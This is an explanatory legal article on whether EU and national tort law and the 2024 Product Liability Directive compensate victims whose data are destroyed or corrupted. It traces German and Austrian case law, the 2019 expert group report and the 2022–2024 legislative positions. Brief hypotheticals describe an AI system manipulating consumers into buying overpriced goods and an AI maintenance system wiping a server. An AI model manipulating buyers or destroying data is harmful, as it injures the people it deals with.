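# Compensation for destroyed or corrupted data in EU liability law for AI and other products

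## Why data did not count as property in much of European tort law

When a person or a product destroys or corrupts someone else's files, the person who lost them may want compensation from whoever was responsible. If the two have a contract, it usually settles the matter. Otherwise the claim falls under tort law, which governs compensation for harm and does not require a contract between the parties. Tort law in the European Union is mostly national. The main exception is liability for defective products, which the EU first harmonised through Council Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive).

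National tort rules and the 1985 Directive were developed for injured people and broken objects, and data fit neither category well. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group advising the European Commission, recommended that the destruction of a victim's data should count as damage under specific conditions. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive) now includes an EU rule on this for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The difficulty that both texts address is older and comes from how tort law selects the losses it compensates.

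### Protected interests and pure economic loss

A victim can claim in tort only for damage to an interest that the law protects, and the protected interests vary between legal systems. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies found agreement across Europe on protecting against personal injury and damage to physical property, but not against pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from either. Some countries allow no tort claim for pure economic loss. Others allow one only under further conditions, such as a contract between the parties or the breach of a specific rule of conduct.

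In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Wendehorst, who was a member of the expert group, distinguishes pure economic loss from economic loss that follows from an injury. If a medical AI system causes an operation to fail, the patient can recover the hospital bill because it follows from a bodily injury. Consumers whom an AI system manipulates into buying overpriced goods lose only money, which is pure economic loss. Wendehorst writes that the usual reason for restricting compensation for pure economic loss is that liability for mere negligence could grow without limit if every financial consequence counted. Legal systems therefore require a further element, such as the infringement of a clearly defined property right.

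If a stranger carelessly deletes someone's files, the victim's right to recover the cost of restoring them depends on whether the stranger damaged the victim's property.

### Two definitions of a thing

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies compared the German and Austrian civil codes to show why Europe had no common view on whether the loss of data is a loss of property. § 90 of the German Civil Code defines things as corporeal objects, while the definition in § 285 of the Austrian Civil Code also includes intangible things.

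The German definition matters because § 823(1) of the Civil Code makes a person liable for intentional or negligent injury to life, body, health, freedom, property or an "other right", and property here means ownership of things. A file is not a physical object, so nobody owns it in this sense, and deleting it does not by itself injure property. Other provisions allow claims when the deletion is deliberate. § 823(2) covers breaches of protective statutes, including § 303a of the Criminal Code, which makes altering data an offence, and § 826 covers intentional harm contrary to good morals. The *Bericht vom 15. Mai 2017* (2017) of the German state justice ministers' working group, the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, explains that a victim with no other basis for a claim may be left with claims for intentional interference only. In that case, someone who carelessly wipes the files owes nothing.

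An Austrian claimant can at least argue that the file is itself a thing, because Austrian law defines things widely. This removes one obstacle but does not win the case, since the wide definition does not create a settled right of ownership in data. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition stated in its *Argumentarium Dateneigentum* that ownership of data existed neither in EU law nor in the law of any Member State.

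### Lost data as damage to the storage medium

Lawyers could get round the problem by treating the loss of data as damage to the storage medium, the physical object that holds the data. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies gives an example in its Illustration 25. A keeps all her files on the hard disk of her home computer. Her neighbour B negligently damages the computer, making the files illegible.

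A's hard disk is a corporeal object, so if B negligently damages it, B has unlawfully injured A's property and is liable whatever the legal nature of data. The court takes the lost files into account when it calculates damages. Because their loss results from damage to property, the cost of restoring them is not pure economic loss.

In that example the machine itself is damaged. The case is harder when the disk survives and only the files disappear. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ thought that the solution often still worked, because altering or deleting data physically changes the medium. German courts disagreed with each other, as a legal opinion from the German research project ABIDA explains. On 7 November 1995 the Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe accepted that deleting stored data injured the ownership of the medium. German law recognises such an injury when someone damages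 the substance of a thing, takes it away or impairs its intended use. An owner whose files are gone can no longer use the disk as he pleases, because he can't call up those files from it. On 10 May 1996 the Regional Court of Konstanz refused to find an injury to property.

ABIDA sides with the sceptics on this point, because a storage medium is intended for storing and retrieving data in general, and a wiped disk can still do that. The objection is serious, but it is hard to reconcile with a comparison made by supporters of the Karlsruhe view, who argue that erasing a tape recording infringes ownership of the tape. An erased tape can also be used again, so if its owner has a claim, it is hard to see why the owner of a wiped disk should not.

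A case about a computer game shows how much money can be at stake when a disk is worth very little. On 22 March 1997 the 12-year-old son of a freelancer tried to install a game on the office computer of an engineering firm that planned industrial control systems. Shortly afterwards most of the data on the hard disk turned out to be destroyed or unusable. In a first round of litigation, father and son were held liable for 70 per cent of the damage to the computer, "software and hardware". The firm's owner bore the remaining 30 per cent because he had no backup copies.

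The second round of litigation concerned the amount of damages and reached the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, in December 2008. The trial court had put the cost of restoring the files at about 969,000 Deutschmarks and awarded the owner €346,966.31. The appeal court cut this to €322.11, 70 per cent of the price of a new hard disk. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the lower award. In the judgment, which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces, the court identified the injury as the change that the boy's inputs had triggered in the computer's software, which made the stored files impossible to open.

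The court then explained how to value the missing files. If a template survives, such as a construction drawing on paper, re-entering the file can count as restoration, and the victim can claim the cost. If the file was a unique intellectual creation with no surviving template, the victim can recover only its value. That value depends partly on how much the loss disrupts the business, and a court may also consider the hours employees have spent rebuilding the files, even if the firm paid no extra wages. The owner said that in ten years he had rebuilt only about 300 files, roughly a tenth of the total, because he lacked the money for more.

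The case is good authority on how to value lost data but weaker authority on whether data are property. The judges did not have to decide the second question, because an earlier judgment that bound them had already established liability. Still, nobody in the case doubted that the firm's owner could sue over a machine in his own office, and the files at stake in his claim were worth far more than the disk.

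Austrian courts have also relied on the medium, despite the wider definition in § 285. In a criminal case, OGH (1986), the Austrian Supreme Court held that deleting computer programs can be property damage because it substantially impairs the usefulness of the medium that carried them. Its civil decisions are less informative about classification. In OGH (1990), the court ruled that an employee is liable for lost data only if he acted against instructions, for example by failing to make a backup that his employer had ordered. According to the legal database JUSLINE, the employer had set off a claim of 200,000 schillings against the employee's unpaid wages, alleging that he had deleted part of a software package before leaving.

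In a later Austrian case, police removed the hard disk from an entrepreneur's notebook during a house search in 2015. The disk held his business plans as well as illegal images. The public prosecutor later dropped the investigation but ordered the disk destroyed, and the entrepreneur never got the chance to copy his plans. The tablet with his backup came back locked after repeated wrong PIN entries. He sued the state for €171,000, for 1,140 hours of reconstruction at €150 an hour. The trial court accepted the claim in principle because the authorities should have let him save the harmless files first. In OGH (2020), the Supreme Court decided only that he could bring the claim himself although he was insolvent, and sent the case back. It did not rule on whether the plans were property.

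### When someone else owns the medium

The storage-medium solution works only if the claimant has a right in the medium. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ notes that German courts protect lawful possession as well as ownership under § 823(1), so a person who rents a computer is in much the same position as one who has bought it. But a customer who keeps files on a cloud provider's server neither owns nor possesses that server. If a visiting contractor negligently wrecks it, the provider can sue for the machine, while the customer who lost her files has no damaged object of her own on which to base a claim.

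German law offers her several substitutes, each with a condition she may not meet. Her contract with the provider helps only if the provider is responsible for the loss, and it gives her no claim against the contractor. German courts sometimes let one person claim for another's loss, and the working group considered this route, though the law professor Florian Faust doubted that it fitted such cases. The general right of personality may protect her if the content of the files is personal enough. A business can invoke a right in its established operations, but, as ABIDA points out, the interference must be directed at the business as such.

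The outcome thus depends on where the files were stored. Wendehorst calls any distinction between data on the victim's own medium and data stored elsewhere "completely outdated", since the various forms of storage serve the same purpose. Losing customer records does the same harm whether they were kept in a paper folder, on an office disk or in the cloud. Wendehorst does not conclude that the law should treat data exactly like tangible property, and this reservation had a long history in the German debate.

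### Data as an "other right" under § 823(1)

One way to close the gap was to protect data directly, as an "other right" under § 823(1), rather than through ownership of the storage medium. In 1998, two German lawyers, Meier and Wehlau, proposed a right in one's own stock of data. Later supporters included Gerald Spindler, who went on to sit on the expert group. Faust and Andreas Spickhoff were among the opponents.

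An "other right" must let its holder use something and exclude others from it, and it must resemble the rights that the provision already protects. ABIDA considers these conditions met for stored data. In a 2008 ruling on covert online searches, the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, from which ABIDA derives a general power to exclude others from stored data. On this view, a right that protects only against specific acts, including deletion, manipulation and unauthorised copying, is legally sounder than straining to find that a working disk is damaged. The right would belong to the person who arranges the storage or on whose behalf it is arranged. It would also protect cloud customers, because it does not depend on who owns the server.

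The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ set out a general case against exclusive rights in data. Ownership of objects makes sense because one person's use interferes with another's. Data are non-rival, so any number of people can use copies without diminishing the original. An exclusive right also restricts competition and the free flow of information. The group saw no general formula for identifying who would hold such a right. Data from a farm machine might belong to its owner, its driver, the farmer who hired the contractor, the manufacturer, the IT service that collects the data or the repair shop. One proposed test gives the right to whoever technically creates the data. Without an exception, that test would give a hacker a right in the malware he had installed on someone else's computer.

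Non-rivalry is a strong reason not to grant a monopoly on using data, but a weak reason to reject liability for destroying them, because once the only copy is deleted, nobody can use it. Identifying the holder is a harder problem, because a claim for damages needs a claimant and several people may have an interest in the same machine data. ABIDA also concedes that people must remain free to use information about themselves even when it is part of someone else's protected stock, so the limits of the right would need very fine adjustment.

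### The 1985 Directive

EU product liability law did not fill the gap. The 1985 Directive made producers strictly liable, so victims had to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault. Article 9 confined this liability to death, personal injury, and damage to or destruction of an "item of property" other than the defective product itself. The item had to be of a type ordinarily intended for private use, and the victim had to have used it mainly for private purposes. Property damage also had to exceed 500 ECU, the accounting unit that preceded the euro. Germany implemented this threshold as a deduction, so victims bore the first €500 themselves.

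The Directive did not mention data or define an item of property. In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice of the EU left the precise content of the heads of damage to national legislatures, so whether data counted as a thing again became a question of national law. The German statute covers damage to a thing, a term read in light of § 90. The Austrian statute expressly requires a corporeal thing, so the wide definition in § 285 did not help.

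A consumer who lost files because of a defective product therefore had to attach the loss to a damaged object, and the conditions of Article 9 made this difficult. If a faulty power supply burned out a computer she had bought separately, the computer was a damaged item of private property, and she could try to claim the cost of recovering the files as a consequence of that damage. If a defective external drive failed and destroyed the photographs on it, the damaged object was the defective product itself, which Article 9 excluded. Files in the cloud were stored on someone else's commercial servers. The engineering firm with the ruined control plans would have had no claim under the Directive even for its hard disk, because it used the computer for business.

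## What the 2019 expert report recommended

The European Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018, with two formations. According to Wendehorst, stakeholders largely dominated the one that dealt with the 1985 Directive, and it never published an official report. The other, the New Technologies Formation, consisted mainly of academics. Its 16 members met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019, studied cases such as smart homes, drones and autonomous cars, and published their report in November 2019.

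The Commission asked the experts whether existing liability rules still suited technologies such as AI, advanced robotics and connected devices. They could recommend changes beyond existing national and EU legislation, but only on liability outside contract, and not on safety rules or technical standards. This limited what they could recommend on lost data, because one of their proposed grounds for liability depends on rules that others have to write.

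### Key Finding 32

In Key Finding 32, the expert group listed four alternative situations in which damage to data may lead to liability:

- **Contract:** liability arises from a contract.
- **Property:** liability arises from interference with a property right in the storage medium, or with another interest that the applicable law protects as a property right.
- **Breach of a rule:** the conduct that caused the damage infringed criminal law, or another legally binding rule whose purpose is to avoid such damage.
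- **Intent:** someone intended to cause harm.

The group's examples of damage to data are deletion, deterioration, contamination, encryption, alteration and suppression. Data can therefore be damaged even if no file is lost, as when ransomware encrypts files so that their owner cannot read them. The list does not include copying or disclosure. The group dealt with the release of private data separately, as a matter of personality rights and data protection law.

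The group listed contract first among its four grounds for compensation, although its mandate excluded contractual liability. It explained that most legal systems have little difficulty with contractual claims for lost data, especially if the other party was negligent. The other three grounds closely resemble the German provisions on property and "other rights", protective statutes and intentional harm, so the finding alone would have changed little for a German victim. Its practical effect depended on whether legislators or courts would recognise a protected interest in data, or adopt binding rules against destroying them.

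### Why the group attached conditions

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought that digital technology had mostly brought gradual changes in the kinds of damage people suffer. The exception was damage to data, which had become so much more important that the change could count as disruptive. Because much of people's lives and "property" had become digital, the group no longer thought it appropriate to limit liability to the tangible world. It also objected more generally to victims of digital technology receiving less compensation than victims in a functionally equivalent situation involving conventional technology. By that standard, someone who loses a digital photo album should not be worse off than someone whose paper album burns.

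The group decided against treating data exactly like tangible property, although this reasoning alone would justify doing so. People constantly access and modify data that others control. Sending an email changes the recipient's mailbox, and opening a web page usually adds a line to a log on someone else's server. The group feared that prohibiting all such access and changes, and making anyone who broke the prohibition liable, would create excessive liability risks, so it required a further reason for holding someone liable.

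This is a convincing argument against a ban on access. It is weaker against a rule that covers only the negligent destruction of data, since most everyday changes to other people's data cause no loss. The number of possible victims is a better reason for caution. One careless act in a data centre can wipe the files of thousands of customers, and the person responsible cannot know who they are or what their files are worth.

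Tort law usually deals with this problem, as it does with pure economic loss, by requiring a further element, such as the infringement of a clearly defined right. The expert group cited the Principles of European Tort Law, a model set of rules by legal scholars, which give an interest more protection the more valuable, precisely defined and obvious it is. Stored data may be very valuable, but the interest in it is less obvious because a stranger looking at a server cannot see whose files are on it.

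### The rejected intellectual property test

The expert group discussed at some length whether to base liability on intellectual property law, which offered a clearly defined right. A person who destroyed data would then be liable in tort if copyright, database protection, trade secret protection or a similar regime covered the data. The group decided against this because legislators create these rights to protect intellectual achievement, which has little to do with why a particular copy on a particular medium deserves protection.

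In Illustration 26, A keeps all her files with a cloud provider, C. B negligently damages C's servers, through no fault of C's, and the files disappear. A may hold the copyright in the texts and photos, other people may hold it, or the files may contain valuable machine data in which nobody has any intellectual property right. The group could see no reason why B's liability should differ between these three cases.

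An intellectual property test would often give the claim to the wrong person. If A's folder contains pictures by a professional photographer, the photographer keeps the copyright and probably has other copies, while A has lost her only copy. If the folder contains machine data, nobody would have a claim under the test, even if A's business depended on the data.

### Insecure cloud storage

In Illustration 24, A again stores her files with C under a contract, but this time C has failed to secure the storage properly, and an unknown hacker deletes all her photos. The expert group concluded that C would normally be liable to A in contract for economic loss, such as the cost of restoring the files. National law would determine whether A could also recover for the loss of family memories. If she could not, her claim might be worth nothing, because family photos rarely have a market price and cannot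 be restored if no copy survives.

The group noted that contractual liability is usually limited by the contract itself, and sometimes by legislation. But in Germany, Austria and Greece, and to some extent in Denmark, someone who did not sign the contract but is close enough to the customer, such as a family member, can rely on contractual duties that also protect them. If A's husband kept his photos in the same account, he might also have a claim against C.

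The other grounds help A less. She has no property right in C's server. The hacker committed a crime and probably intended harm, but A cannot identify the hacker and so cannot sue. Because hackers are hard to trace, the group recommended considering public compensation for victims of cybercrime, modelled on schemes for victims of violent crime. But it had serious personal injuries in mind, so the loss of A's photos would not qualify.

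Sometimes the provider itself deletes the files. Koukal (2026), in *Liability for Wrongful Data Deletion in Cloud Services*, describes how cloud providers increasingly use automated moderation to find content that is illegal or breaks their policies, and how these systems can remove users' files by mistake. Contract remains the obvious basis for a claim, subject to the provider's terms. Intent is a poor basis because Key Finding 32 requires an intention to cause harm, which a provider that wrongly considers a file illegal does not necessarily have.

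### A third party damages the server

Illustration 26 is harder because A has no contract with B, who caused the loss. Her contract with C may not help her, since C was not negligent. B did not intend any harm, and negligently damaging a server is often not a crime. In Germany, for example, the offence of altering data requires intent. Unless B broke some other rule meant to protect stored data, A has to rely on the property ground.

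The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies did not specify whose property right in the storage medium the defendant must have infringed. If B damages C's server and A's files on it are lost, A can recover on a generous reading, under which infringing any owner's right is enough. On a narrow reading, the right must belong to the claimant, so C can claim for the server but A cannot recover for her files.

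The narrow reading fits the report better. Key Finding 32 requires that liability "arises from" the interference, and in ordinary tort law a person who interferes with property is liable to whoever holds the property right. The group also acknowledged that treating lost data as damage to the medium gives unsatisfactory results when someone other than the medium's owner has the protected interest in the data. This problem would largely disappear if any owner's right were enough.

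A must therefore show that the applicable law protects another of her interests as property. The group gave possession as an example of an interest that has effect against third parties, but a cloud customer does not possess the provider's server. In Germany, A would need the court to accept the disputed "other right" in stored data. Where national law recognises no comparable interest, she probably cannot recover from B.

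The group said only that copyright should make no difference in Illustration 26, not whether B should be liable. This left the most awkward case of cloud storage to national law, where the distinction that Wendehorst later called outdated could still apply.

### A hacker deletes the files

In Illustration 27, B hacks into the cloud storage and deletes A's files. The expert group considered that this is normally a crime and that B should be liable. It cited the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, as an example of international law that makes such acts unlawful. Who owns the server no longer matters, because the claim is based on B's conduct rather than on which object B damaged.

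B would usually be liable on the ground of intent too, and the group believed that most jurisdictions would agree. But the two grounds do not always both apply. A hacker who wipes a server to hide a break-in may not wish to harm the customers whose files disappear. Those customers could still rely on the breach of criminal law, without having to prove that the hacker meant them harm.

### Safety rules and Article 82 of the GDPR

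The ground of breach also covers legally binding rules outside criminal law whose purpose is to avoid damage to data. The expert group gave product safety legislation as an example and recommended that legislators state this purpose in the text. Otherwise a victim may have to argue that a rule has this purpose. If B in Illustration 26 started a fire in the data centre by ignoring a fire regulation, for example, A would have to show that the regulation protects stored data as well as people and buildings.

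Another recommendation, Key Finding 24, would make such claims easier to prove. If someone breaks a safety rule and the kind of damage it was meant to prevent follows, the burden of proving causation, fault or the existence of a defect should be reversed. In the group's example, an internet-connected kettle lacks the protection against hacking that a new rule requires for household devices, and someone hacks the victim's Wi-Fi in a way that is typical of such security gaps. The producer would then have to prove that a different device was responsible. If the hacker also wiped the victim's laptop, and the rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm, Key Finding 32 would allow compensation for the lost files, and Key Finding 24 would spare the victim from proving how the hacker got in.

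The group used Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, as its model for a clearly drafted rule. Article 82 expressly imposes liability for damage caused by infringing the regulation. Wendehorst calls this "non-compliance liability" and notes that it always needs a separate set of rules to define the duties. The GDPR contains such rules, including a duty to protect personal data against accidental loss. In Illustration 24, A might therefore have a claim against C under Article 82 as well as under her contract, if the photos count as personal data and C's poor security infringed the regulation.

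Article 82 of the GDPR would not help her in Illustration 26. As the European Commission explained in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022), which accompanied a proposal for a new product liability directive, liability under the GDPR concerns controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, who do so on their behalf. A contractor who knocks over a server is normally neither. Much machine data is also not personal data. A similar provision for other data would need its own list of duties and of the people bound by them, and the group's mandate did not include writing safety rules.

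### Criticism of the report

Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, make seven criticisms of the report, none about damage to data. They reject, among other things, the broad category of "emerging digital technologies", the distinction between high-risk and low-risk applications, and the complete exclusion of legal personality for machines. They add that they do not question the parts of the report they do not discuss, so their article neither supports nor opposes Key Finding 32. Several of their arguments are still relevant to how well that recommendation would work.

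Bertolini and Episcopo doubt that reversing the burden of proof when a product breaks a safety rule helps victims much, because a victim must first prove the breach, and the technical analysis may cost about as much as certifying the product. In their view, a breach of mandatory safety rules should establish liability automatically. Key Finding 32 partly reflects this view, since it treats the breach of a protective rule as a ground for liability as well as a reason to shift the burden of proof. The victim would still have to pay for evidence of the breach.

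Wendehorst later explained why automatic liability could go too far. Some requirements in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, such as those on data governance and record-keeping, improve quality or make monitoring easier, and breaching them does not in itself make a system harmful. Wendehorst would let such a breach shift the burden of proof but not trigger liability. The same distinction makes sense for lost data, because a missing backup function may be the reason files disappeared, whereas a gap in the technical documentation usually is not.

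Bertolini and Episcopo also warn that the cost of experts will discourage small claims. The expert group wanted producers to equip technology with logs where appropriate, and it proposed a presumption in the victim's favour if the logs are missing or the victim cannot get reasonable access to them. Bertolini and Episcopo reply that a producer can hand over the logs and leave the victim to pay someone to interpret them. For consumers who lose data, the expert's fee can easily exceed the value of the files. The group also proposed reversing the burden of proving fault when the difficulties or costs of proving it are disproportionate. This would help in some cases, but victims would still have to prove causation.

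Key Finding 32 concerns a type of loss rather than a type of technology, so the objection to a single regime for very different technologies has less force here. Critics who raise it want separate rules for drones, medical software, financial algorithms and other technologies because the risks and markets differ, and the expert group itself accepted that no single solution could suit every risk. But a customer who loses her files is equally badly off whether a drone, a robot or a person hit the server.

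Bertolini and Episcopo fear that vague recommendations on the burden of proof would lead Member States to adopt different solutions, and they prefer substantive rules at EU level. Key Finding 32 is open to the same objection, because its property ground refers to "the applicable law". Two customers who lose identical files in the same data centre could be treated differently if different national laws apply to their claims. The expert group recognised this risk for liability rules in general, and warned that even harmonising parts of the law, as the 1985 Directive had done, does not always produce uniform results.

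## How the idea fared in EU proposals from 2020 to 2024

The expert group had left much of the decision on lost data to national law. To address liability for new technologies, EU institutions then worked on rules for people and companies whose AI systems cause harm and, separately, on a revision of the 1985 Directive on defective products. Only the revision produced a rule on data.

### Liability for AI

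On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation on civil liability for AI and attached a draft. The draft would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, and operators of other systems liable unless they proved that they were not at fault. It defined harm, without mentioning data, as an adverse effect on a person's life, health or physical integrity, damage to the property of a person or company, or significant immaterial harm that leads to a verifiable economic loss.

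Someone whose files an AI system had deleted could have argued that the files were property, which would have reopened the old dispute about what counts as a thing. Or she could have claimed significant immaterial harm, with the cost of restoring the files as her economic loss. The recitals required considerable detriment and an objective impairment of personal interests, and losing all her family photographs might have qualified. But if nobody could restore the photographs, she might have had no verifiable economic loss, so the worst cases could have gone uncompensated.

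In September 2022 the Commission proposed a more modest instrument, the AI liability directive, which would have given claimants easier access to information and a lighter burden of proof in fault-based claims under national law. Under recital 10, national law would still have determined which types of damage give rise to a claim, what counts as fault and how damages are calculated. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the parallel proposal on product liability, states that the AI initiative "creates no new route to compensation".

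Suppose a contractor carelessly sets up an AI maintenance system, and the system wipes a cloud provider's server in Germany. The AI liability directive might have helped a customer prove that the contractor's carelessness caused the deletion. She would still have needed a German court to accept that her files on someone else's server were a protected interest.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The proposal would have given people who lose data more help with evidence, but not a right to compensation.

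In October 2026, MEPs called for the directive's revival and the Commission defended its withdrawal (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split in a plenary debate on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. The centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, although Stanciuc notes that parts of the Act are not yet in force.

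Kokalari's answer does not help someone who has lost files, because the AI Act regulates how companies build and supply AI systems but does not let victims claim damages. Van Sparrentak's proposal addresses a gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to recent incidents involving AI agents, some of them during testing. EU product liability applies only to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, which may exclude a model still being tested. But if a new act copied the 2022 proposal, national law would still decide whether lost data count as damage.

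### The Commission's case for covering data

In its impact assessment on product liability, the European Commission discussed lost files under the heading "damage to digital property". Its main example was a defective external drive that erases the contents of a computer's hard disk without physically damaging the computer. Under the 1985 Directive, consumers in some Member States could claim the cost of restoring the content or buying new software licences, while consumers in others could do so only if the disk itself was damaged. In a 2012 Bulgarian case, a court accepted in principle that a claimant could be compensated for content that a defective drive had erased from his computer, but he could not prove that the content had been there.

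The Commission considered three ways of adapting the Directive to digital products:

- **No new types of damage:** manufacturers would become liable for defective updates and for digital services that their products need, but compensation would remain limited to personal injury and property damage.
- **Digital property:** safety-relevant software would count as a product in its own right, and victims could claim material losses from damage to digital property.
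- **Fundamental rights:** victims could also claim for privacy infringements, data protection breaches and discrimination, including non-material losses.

The proposal followed the impact assessment's middle option on data. This option covered the cost of restoring music, videos or programs, but not the distress of losing family photographs.

The Commission's impact assessment described the planned change to the law as a clarification that damage to digital property is compensable as property damage. The proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), instead lists property damage and data loss as separate types of damage. A court applying the proposal would therefore not have had to decide whether a file is property, the question that had divided German and Austrian law.

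The expected costs were small. The European Commission assumed that covering digital property would raise annual product liability insurance costs by 1 to 2 per cent for makers of electronic devices. It expected around 6 per cent more claims involving these manufacturers, in and out of court. For the middle option as a whole, including its rules on software and on products from outside the EU, it estimated the following yearly increases across the EU:

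| | Increase per year |
|---|---|
| Product liability insurance costs | €4.35 million to €8.69 million |
| Legal costs | €1.12 million to €2.75 million |
| Compensation paid to victims | €0.15 million to €22.13 million |

The highest estimate for compensation is almost 150 times the lowest, so the range is a poor guide to what victims would actually receive. The Commission had few cases to work with, as an evaluation of the 1985 Directive had found only one case from 2000 to 2016 that involved new technological developments. The forecasts relied on expert assumptions about insurance costs and the number of claims, and do not show how often defective products destroy data.

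### What businesses and consumer groups wanted

The Commission received 291 responses to its public consultation, which ran from October 2021 to January 2022. Of the 280 respondents who answered the question about data, 168 (60 per cent) agreed that producers should be liable for "damage to data". Support was 87 per cent among consumer representatives and citizens, and 18 per cent among businesses and their associations.

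The overall figure of 60 per cent depends heavily on who took part. Citizens submitted 123 responses and industry 110, while consumer organisations submitted only 10. The European Commission warned that some respondents may have read "damage to data" as including the loss of personal data or of digital assets in general. This ambiguity cannot easily explain such a large gap between the two sides, but the 60 per cent figure does not measure support for the narrower rule that the Commission proposed.

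Many businesses opposed any change to the Directive. Associations including CCIA Europe (technology companies), GSMA (the mobile industry) and the American Chamber of Commerce doubted the need for new legislation. Some businesses preferred guidelines on the existing rules, and some argued that courts could deal with new technologies case by case. Software companies feared that the law would treat too many programs as products, and pointed out that they cannot control how customers use their software. Several industry associations also wanted to keep the €500 threshold for property damage.

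Guidelines would not have solved the problem of lost data, because they could not have changed the German Civil Code, under which a thing must be corporeal. The Commission had already asked the other formation of the expert group to help draft guidance on the 1985 Directive. That formation's members could not agree on how far the Directive covered software, and the guidance was never completed.

Businesses and insurers argued more convincingly that non-material damage is hard to insure, because emotional harm is subjective and its cost is hard to predict. This is a good reason for caution about compensating distress over lost photographs, but a weaker objection to paying for restoration, since the victim can produce an invoice. Even so, a single faulty update could delete many customers' files at once, and the Commission noted that existing insurance usually covered digital property only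 if the storage device was physically damaged.

The European consumer organisation BEUC based its case on equal treatment, objecting that consumers with the same loss had different rights depending on the Member State. BEUC also thought it essential to treat software as a product in its own right, because consumers can buy programs separately from hardware. This matters for data because the program that deletes the files may come from a different company than the computer. Consumer organisations also wanted to abolish the €500 threshold and argued that compensation for non-material damage would improve access to justice.

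### Three positions on the data clause

The Commission's draft covered material losses resulting from the "loss or corruption of data that is not used exclusively for professional purposes". It therefore excluded a company's accounting records but covered a folder that someone used for both family and business. The Commission also dropped the €500 threshold, so victims could claim for smaller losses.

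The Member States' governments, negotiating through the Council, adopted their position in June 2023. They kept the Commission's wording on data and added that victims could also claim non-material losses where national law allows it. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a table comparing the three positions, shows that the Council also wanted to state that pure economic loss alone does not trigger liability. Lost data would still have been covered because the draft listed it as a separate type of damage.

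Parliament took a narrower position in October 2023. It covered only the "destruction or irreversible corruption" of data, excluded data with any professional use and required the victim's material loss to exceed €1,000. According to its proposed recital, the threshold was meant to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits.

Parliament's concern was reasonable because one defect can affect many people, but the threshold was a crude solution. The European Commission estimated that the legal costs of taking a product liability case to court range from €500 to €40,000, so many people with small losses would not have sued anyway. The threshold would have mattered more in collective actions, where sharing the costs makes small claims worth bringing. The Commission had rejected a lower threshold for property damage because any fixed amount has a greater effect in countries where consumer goods are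 cheaper. The same objection applies to data if restoration costs less in some countries than in others.

Parliament proposed stricter limits on compensation for data than for physical property. A laptop used for both work and private purposes would have been covered, but the files on it would not. Parliament also wanted to encourage Member States to compensate very small businesses for damage to property they used only for work, so a freelancer might have recovered the price of a computer but not the cost of restoring the files on it.

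The word "irreversible" caused a different problem, because Parliament's recital included the cost of recovering or restoring data. If a specialist can repair a corrupted file, its corruption is arguably not irreversible, so a manufacturer could have used the clause's wording to resist paying for the repair.

Parliament also explained in a recital that losing data need not cause a material loss if the victim has a backup or can download the files again. A court could reduce or refuse compensation if the victim had carelessly failed to keep a second copy of files that people normally back up. The German engineering firm in the computer game case had borne 30 per cent of its loss for this reason.

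### The compromise

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted the 2024 Directive in October 2024. The Directive covers the "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes". Parliament secured the exclusion of data with any professional use, but gave up the €1,000 threshold and the word "irreversible".

The following example shows how the texts differ. A defective program deletes a woman's photographs, she has no other copy, and a specialist charges €900 to restore them. She can prove the defect and that it caused the deletion. In one version she uses the photographs only privately, and in the other she also uses them to advertise her business. The table shows what she could claim for restoration under each text, and what would change if the specialist charged €1,200.

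| Cost and use of the photographs | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Council, 2023 | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €900, private only | €900 | Nothing | €900 | €900 |
| €900, private and business | €900 | Nothing | €900 | Nothing |
| €1,200, private only | €1,200 | €1,200 | €1,200 | €1,200 |
| €1,200, private and business | €1,200 | Nothing | €1,200 | Nothing |

Parliament's text allowed compensation only if the loss exceeded €1,000. Unlike the German version of the old €500 threshold, it did not provide for a deduction, so someone with a €1,200 loss for private photographs could have claimed the full amount. A victim who lost exactly €1,000 would have received nothing, but one more euro of loss would have allowed a claim for the full €1,001.

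The compromise is better than Parliament's position for people with small private losses, but worse than the Commission's draft for people who use the same files at home and at work. They cannot claim for those files under the 2024 Directive, however large the loss. Even if restoring the photographs cost €20,000, the woman who also used them in her business would have to rely on her contract or national law, either of which might give her a claim.

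Recital 22 of the 2024 Directive justifies the exclusion of mixed-use data by the risk of excessive litigation, the reason Parliament had given for its threshold. That reason supports the threshold better, because a minimum amount removes small claims, which are likely to be the most numerous. The exclusion also removes large claims and lets the parties argue about whether the victim used the files for work.

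### How much the 2019 report influenced the rule

In its impact assessment, the European Commission cited the 2019 report to show that German and Austrian law treat data differently and that some legal systems compensate the cost of restoring digital content. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission mentioned the report only as one of several analyses of how the 1985 Directive dealt with digital technology. It justified covering data by their importance in the digital age and did not attribute the idea to the expert group.

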